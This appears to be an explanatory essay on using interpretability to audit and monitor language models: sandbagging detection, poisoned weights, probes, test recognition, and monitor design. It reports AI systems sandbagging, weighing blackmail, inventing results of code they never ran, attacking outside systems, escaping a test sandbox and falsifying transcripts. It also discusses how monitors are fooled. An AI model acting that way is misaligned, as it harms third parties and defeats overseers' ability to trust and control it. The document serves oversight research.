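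After 160 hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging, and the only model they considered fit for release was a sandbagger. They had relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, though they also had probes trained to detect deception. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger but also reacted to the odd habits of harmless models, so the auditors did not trust them enough to act on their warnings.

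In a second phase, the auditors could train the models, which raised their score to two out of five. Later analysis showed that training on a single correct answer from a test restored the full ability of both sandbaggers on that test. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. But a developer who wants to measure models' skills accurately can train every model this way, which in this case could correct the flaw without anyone detecting or diagnosing it. Taylor and colleagues warn that the remedy may work less well on a model that underperforms for reasons of its own.

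Shenoy and colleagues later applied an introspection adapter to the same two sandbaggers. The models reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not sandbag. The reports did not match what the sandbaggers did. The higher rate is evidence that something was wrong, but an auditor examining one model would need to know the normal rate of false reports to notice it.

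### Reading the weights without running the model

Goworek and colleagues, the Turing Institute researchers who translated the Breakout network into Python, also tried the most restrictive kind of audit. They gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two small language models as plain text and told it that one was poisoned, meaning that someone had put harmful examples into its training data. Astra could read the files but could not run the models or any other code. If this worked on large models, auditors could check a dangerous system without running it.

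The poisoned models had 190 million parameters and produced gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. A harder test was a choice between two adapters for a larger model. One gave the model a harmless personality, such as a gloomy one, and the other made it lie constantly or run a scam. In the hardest test, the bad adapter caused harm only after a hidden trigger. The last column gives the probability that someone choosing at random would do at least as well.

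| What was wrong with the bad model | Correct choices | Probability by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Poisoned in extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Adapter for lying or scams | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger, less reasoning | 13 of 32 | 89% |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger, more reasoning | 17 of 32 | 43% |

Astra clearly detected the first kind of poisoning, and probably the openly malicious adapters, although the team made only two of those. The result for models poisoned afterwards is weak evidence that Astra can detect them. Astra did no better than chance on the adapters with hidden triggers.

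None of the runs found a trigger or described the bad behaviour. For the model poisoned throughout training, Astra noticed that a few rare tokens had changed from their starting values in one model but not in the other. It concluded that these tokens were the trigger, but they had probably changed because the gibberish contained them. So Astra picked the right model in all ten runs but misunderstood what was wrong with it. In most runs on the model poisoned after training, it wrongly decided that the model had learned to stop writing too early.

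The choice between two models also made the task easier than a real audit. Astra knew that one of them was bad, because "neither" was not a possible answer, and it could look for differences between them. An auditor with a single model has nothing to compare it with. Goworek and colleagues think the comparison explains the perfect score, because the model poisoned throughout training had been trained separately from the clean one and differed from it greatly. The model poisoned afterwards was the clean model with small changes spread across all its weights.

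### Simple probes and sparse autoencoders

Auditors who know what they are looking for may detect it better with a simple method than with a detailed explanation. Anthropic reported in April 2024 that probes could detect when a model with a planted trigger was about to behave dangerously. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared such probes with sparse autoencoders for recognising harmful requests. They chose this task because people care about it whether or not they care about interpretability.

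The researchers used Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google. Some of the harmful requests were disguised to get past the model's refusals, and some of the harmless ones contained alarming text but asked only for something like a word count. The final test used new sources of requests and new disguises. The researchers expected autoencoder features to do well on this test, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

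A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 99.9% of the time, even on new kinds of request. The best single autoencoder feature did much worse. A classifier using about 20 features did nearly as well as the probe on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's copy of the activations. On new kinds of request, this probe scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower than the one trained on the original activations, so the part the autoencoder failed to reproduce contained some of the information needed to recognise harm.

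The autoencoder did reveal a mistake in the experiment's data. Only the harmless examples included questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among those that best separated the two groups. The researchers corrected the data before the comparison, and this correction also helped the linear probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that simple methods can also reveal such mistakes, and that adding autoencoders to a set of ordinary classifiers did not consistently improve it.

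Smith and colleagues decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but kept them for exploring unexpected behaviour. This seems the right use for them. A probe needs labelled examples of a problem, so it can detect harmful requests but cannot discover a fault that nobody has named. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it might suggest where to look for such a fault. AuditBench gives this idea only modest support, since autoencoders rarely led the auditor to a behaviour that good prompting missed.

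### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Researchers usually plant a flaw by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. This can leave traces that a natural flaw would not. Researchers trained one model to keep a particular word secret, and an auditor could find the word by looking for a concept that was active inside the model but absent from the conversation.

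In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviours that nobody had planted. Gemma 3 27B, for example, misread a short piece of code that picks a random number. Called with the values 10 and 2, the code returns numbers from 2 to 11, but the model said 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of the two inputs, "max" and "min", had misled it. When the researchers changed them to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

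The researchers collected many such cases and asked a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Opus always saw the conversation, and in some runs it could also use one of three tools that read activations. None of the tools improved its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier games with planted flaws. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever said that the first caused the second. Output from the most verbose tool, which describes activations in ordinary language, explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where one existed.

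Karvonen and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a planted flaw adds something foreign, which stands out. The cause of a natural behaviour is often an ordinary part of the prompt, and the auditor has to work out which part. Their experiment doesn't rule out tools that alter activations, because it didn't test them. It also covered only behaviours that someone could explain by editing the prompt, and interpretability would be most valuable where no such edit exists.

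Planting a flaw can also make it artificially hard to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports that the training used to plant flaws had damaged many models from earlier auditing experiments. Some had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" and could no longer explain their decisions. Others repeated themselves in ordinary conversation. One common tool shows which words a model's activity favours partway through its computation. Among 19 models with planted quirks, this tool worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. Experiments on damaged models may therefore underestimate some tools, while traces of narrow training lead to overestimates of others.

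Another experiment by Shenoy and colleagues suggests that flaws are harder to report when they are not the latest addition to a model. With their original adapter, models described two planted behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers. When the researchers trained a new adapter on models that had contained the behaviour from the start, making it part of the background, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. A flaw that arises early in training would also be part of the background.

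### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose that an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and has a method that finds 60% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a flaw becomes:

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 0.04

The audit has reduced the risk by more than half, but a 4% chance is still far from ruling out a flaw. For the AuditBench models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate was 22%. At that rate, an audit that finds nothing lowers the chance of a flaw only from 10% to 8%. Both calculations also assume that the method finds natural flaws as often as planted ones, which the work of Karvonen and colleagues gives reason to doubt.

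An auditor can get somewhat stronger evidence about a specific suspicion. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model should learn a behaviour more easily if it already has it in some hidden form. They train the model on obvious examples of the suspected behaviour but adjust only a small fraction of the available weights. They then calculate:

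recovered share = score after training a fraction of the weights / score after training all of them

A high share suggests that the behaviour was already there. The fraction of weights trained has to be right, because no model learns anything if it is too small, and every model learns the behaviour if it is too large. In one experiment, five models misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers. Ten prompting methods failed to distinguish these models from sound ones, but training 5% of the weights did so without the auditor needing to know the trigger.

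The method also worked on a flaw that nobody had planted. In a very large search, earlier researchers had found prompts that make the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adjustable weights, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours. They have not yet compared the method with simpler ones in a realistic audit.

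A share of zero is some evidence that a model does not have the behaviour, which is more than most audits provide. But each test covers only one behaviour, which somebody has to suspect first, so an overseer could test a hundred behaviours this way and learn nothing about any others.

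## Interpretability in the oversight of deployed models

Developers of large language models use partial explanations to check networks that they intend to keep running. Anthropic reports many such checks in its system cards, the documents it publishes with each new model. It repeatedly examines whether the model behaved well in testing because it had recognised the test.

### Recognising a test

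Anthropic tested its models in invented situations that tempted them to blackmail someone, attempt a murder or frame a person for a financial crime. In October 2025, it left the full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 out of the system card because the model often wrote that the situation looked like a test. Anthropic expected that it had also recognised tests without mentioning them, and did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real emergency (system card, quoted by Willison, 2025).

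Anthropic later developed a way to look for such unspoken recognition. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, search a model's activity for words that it is ready to say but has not said. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, works as follows:

1. They run the model on 1,000 texts. At each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activity at one token would change the final layer's activity at that token and later ones.
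2. They average these effects into one table of numbers, J, for each layer.
3. To read the activity h at a layer, they multiply it by J, rescale the result and multiply it by W, the weights that normally turn the final layer's activity into a score for every possible token.
4. They list the tokens with the highest scores.

scores = W × rescaled(J × h)

A change in activity may lead to a certain word in one text for reasons specific to that text. Averaging over many texts keeps the general tendency to produce the word.

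The researchers applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a blackmail scenario. The model has access to a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "survival" and "shutdown", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions in the model's activity that correspond to 28 test-related words and word fragments, and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

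| | Model wrote that it was a test | Model attempted blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71% | 0 of 180 runs |
| Test-related directions removed | 3% | 13 of 180 runs |

The altered model still refused in most runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognising the test. But the original score of zero was too favourable. The model also probably noticed the test in many of the roughly 52 original runs where its written reasoning did not mention one. At the altered model's rate of blackmail, we would expect nearly four attempts in those runs, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2%. This inference could fail if removing the directions also affected the model in some other way.

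The lens can also make behaviour look less suspicious. An automated tester gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and told the user about made-up progress in interpretability. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading the results. This suggests that the model left them out because it took them for a prompt injection (text planted to manipulate a model), although that does not excuse inventing the progress.

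Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on the model with a hidden objective that Anthropic's auditors had investigated in 2025. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared near the top of the list even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared for a version without the objective. The lens picked up signs of a goal that introspection adapters had never got the model to mention. However, the researchers already knew which two words to look for, and an auditor who didn't know them would have had to notice them among ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

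The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the model. When the researchers suppressed the activity that the lens can detect, the model still wrote fluently, though it struggled with complicated reasoning. Much of what a model does therefore involves activity that the lens can't detect, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that this might include a well-practised form of misbehaviour.

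### Activity described in ordinary language

Anthropic's other main tool describes activations in whole paragraphs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. It does not directly reward true descriptions, so a description can include a false sentence if that sentence helps the second copy rebuild the activation.

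In some cases, editing the description of an activation and feeding the rebuilt activation back into the model changed the model's output. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* treats this as causal evidence for those examples only and recommends that auditors confirm recurring themes by other means. It also reports that the descriptions mentioned a test on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark but in under 1% of real conversations, which suggests that the tool detects something real.

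Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, explains how the company used these descriptions before release. An AI investigator looked for places where the descriptions differed from what the model had written, and people reviewed the patterns it found. In one conversation, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second version "wins decisively" in its runs, although the model had no way to run code. The descriptions at that point included the statement that the model "never actually ran it in the session".

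Anyone could have seen from the conversation that the report was false, because the model had no tools for running code. The descriptions added evidence that the model was not simply confused about what it had done. A developer might respond to confusion by giving the model clearer information about its tools, but would need to train it differently if it was knowingly making up results.

Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated significant misalignment and released the model. The analysis mostly covered conversations that other monitoring had already flagged, and all the activations came from an early version of the model. The analysis could explain known misbehaviour but could not establish how common it was or rule out other kinds.

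An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed conversations from the automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which was released in November 2026. A second model scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for signs that the audited model had recognised a test. A score of 6 or more means that the recognition influenced something the model did. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported that 43% of conversations reached that score, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

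cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the recognition changed the model's behaviour. Suppose that the model never misbehaved in the 43% of conversations where it recognised a test. All the misbehaviour would then come from the other 57%, and the rate there would be:

1 / 0.57 ≈ 1.8 times the overall rate

An overseer could allow for an error of that size, but the correction might go the other way. In some conversations with Mythos 5.1, the descriptions suggested that the model thought the situation was fake and complied with a harmful request anyway. A model like that could behave better in real use than in tests. Anthropic could measure the effect by removing the test-related directions and repeating the whole audit, as Gurnee and colleagues did for one scenario.

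When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5, it had found only modest effects on behaviour, although the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that the company still rates the risk from misalignment in its newest model as low, and he tentatively agrees.

### A verdict revised after real attacks

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and attributed the attacks to recklessness and biased reasoning.

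In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be from real systems. During the attack, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence only 1% of the time.

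The researchers also returned to points in the transcript, changed what the model could see and let it continue.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Added signs that the internet was real | The model said the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from 11%, but continued just as often (about 45%) |
| Added a line stating outright that the target was on the public internet | It never continued by the same route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the software |
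| Added a reminder of which systems were allowed, as the latest message | It stopped in 90% of runs |
| Added the same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% of runs |

These experiments did the most to change the verdict, and they required no access to the model's internals. If the model had attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation, signs that the situation was real should have made it attack less often. The natural language descriptions, and a second tool that compares the model's internal activity with the activity that usually precedes a given word, only "weakly" suggested that the model's statements did not match its internal state. Anthropic says it trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than these tools, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

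Interpretability had given Anthropic a partial warning. Its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 reported evidence from the model's internals that it represented some of its reckless actions as transgressive while carrying them out. But Anthropic admits that its tests before release gave no sign of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for such behaviour and raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

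In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that neither OpenAI's 51-page report nor the 91-page report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, mentions activations or interpretability. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of those it evaluated. METR had no access to the main model involved, so it could not question the model afterwards.

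Henry sees this as a reason to read models' internals. But OpenAI believes that the system it now uses to monitor written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. That system was not running at the time. Reading internals is most valuable where such a monitor would fail, for instance because the written reasoning is misleading.

### Probes that watch a model in use

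A probe can check a model's activity while the model is answering. Anthropic explained in its 2024 work on models with planted triggers that this might catch deception that isn't visible in the output, because it may be very hard for a model to act deceptively without "thinking" about deception.

Probes also take little computation, because the model produces the activations anyway. A linear probe on a layer with 8,000 activations needs about 8,000 multiplications per token, while a separate monitoring model with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. A developer can therefore run a probe on every conversation.

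The harder problem is false alarms. Even with a probe as accurate as Google DeepMind's for harmful requests, a developer still has to choose the score at which the alarm goes off. Suppose that a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and that at the chosen score the probe catches 90% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

correct alarms = 100 × 0.9 = 90

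false alarms ≈ 10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct, so blocking every flagged conversation would mostly punish innocent users. The developer can instead pass the flagged conversations to a slower and more careful monitor. If that monitor catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it leaves 81 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, which people could review. The two monitors miss the other 19 dangerous conversations. The slower monitor runs on only about one conversation in a thousand.

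This arrangement works only if the two monitors don't fail in the same cases. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth.

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| Live monitors that can block an action | Reliably caught this kind of behaviour |
| Cybersecurity classifiers from Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers that block dangerous actions in coding products | Would have blocked two of three |
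| Monitors that read the written reasoning afterwards | Would have missed Mythos 5 and caught the other two |

The last of these failed because Mythos 5's reasoning convinced both the model and the monitor that the environment was simulated. A probe does not take that reasoning as input, but it could still fail if the model's activity reflected the same mistaken belief. A probe for deception, for example, would have no deception to detect if the model believed its own claim.

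### How much of a model to explain

The people who build and fund interpretability tools disagree about what the tools should achieve. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the company wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compares this goal to medical imaging, in which a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a treatment and scans again to see if it is working. He argues that testing behaviour is not enough when the problem is deceit, just as one cannot identify a terrorist by asking people if they are terrorists.

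Amodei expected a sophisticated and reliable scan of this kind within five to ten years, and feared that very powerful AI would arrive first. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. Claiming to detect "most" problems also requires knowing roughly how many there are, and researchers know this only for flaws they planted themselves. Since Anthropic's pre-release tests missed how reckless Mythos 5 could be, the goal still seems some way off.

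Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reply to Amodei in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They regard AI models as complex systems and, like Charlie Steiner, doubt that an explanation short enough for a person to follow could capture all the weak influences among the parts. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by tracking every molecule, and psychologists do not explain a decision by adding up every neuron's contribution. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect a short explanation to leave out unusual cases in particular, which are often the dangerous ones.

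They also think the field's record is poor. One example is a study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. After months of work, researchers found a group of components involved in one task, but these performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models. They recommend representation engineering, a method their own group works on, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them, for example to make a model more honest. The Jacobian lens is similar in that it reads and removes broad patterns without explaining the circuits that produce them. Its results therefore support their advice about where to look, but count against their broader claim that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". As they point out, Amodei's comparison to an MRI scan may fit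 their approach better than his, because a scan shows which areas of a brain are active but cannot follow a thought from neuron to neuron.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, takes a position between these two and regards interpretability as one layer of protection among several. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025 and then turned towards practical goals more generally. In a December post that Henry quotes, it wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as long chains of reasoning by agents in complicated environments. Judged by practical usefulness, a simple probe that helps with a real safety problem is worth more than a detailed circuit that does not.

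The case for full reverse-engineering is that probes cannot find problems nobody has thought to look for. Amodei hopes that developers will one day block every jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) and limit the mistakes a model can make. Both would require an account of nearly everything that can influence the output, because an attacker needs only one path that the developers missed. Leo Gao's team at OpenAI is still working towards complete explanations by training weight-sparse transformers, and people who share this aim can argue that today's tools are weak because the science is unfinished.

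This is a good reason to continue the research, but it does not help an overseer who has to decide this month whether to release a model. Amodei also thinks the work can be useful before it is finished, since each advance makes some problems easier to diagnose.

### When partial evidence can support a decision

An overseer can act on partial evidence if the evidence concerns a specified property, has a known error rate, is not wrong in the same cases as the other checks, and has not become a target of training. Current tools vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

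The property being studied has to be clearly defined and relevant to the decision. In the blackmail experiment, the researchers asked whether recognising a test made Sonnet 4.5 less likely to attempt blackmail, and they could answer by removing the recognition. No one can use a probe or lens to answer "Is this model aligned?" because the question is too vague. A developer who learns that a model recognises tests should rely less on its test results, but this alone does not show that the model is dangerous.

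For most readings of internal activity, nobody has published an error rate. Anthropic warns that its natural language descriptions of this activity can contain made-up details, and it treats a finding as meaningful evidence when a second tool indicates the same concept. To measure an error rate, researchers would need many cases where they independently know the truth, such as conversations where they know whether the model ran some code. As with tests of a surrogate, these cases would have to resemble those that arise in use.

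Two monitors that each miss 20% of dangerous actions will together miss only 4% if their failures are independent, but still 20% if they fail on the same actions. Reading activations as well as text should make shared failures less likely. But in Anthropic's system, a Claude model investigates another Claude model, using descriptions written by a copy of the model under investigation. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to grade bad behaviour, it was more lenient by 0.1 points out of 10 if told that the behaviour came from Claude. A shared blind spot could have a much larger effect and would not show up as leniency.

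The most serious threat to these methods is training a model on their results. Dubach worries that if developers reward a model for activity that the tools describe as harmless, it may learn to produce such activity without changing its behaviour. Amodei's comparison with medicine fails here because a network trained on the results of a scan might learn to look healthy, which a tumour does not do.

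Gurnee and colleagues have shown that training can change what their lens displays. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Afterwards, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens even when nobody interrupted, and the model behaved better. Removing the directions for those words undid most of the improvement, so the words did reflect something that influenced the model's behaviour. But a later version of the model could keep the words and lose the good behaviour. A developer who uses this method should therefore stop treating "honest" in the lens as evidence of honesty, and keep some behavioural tests out of training.
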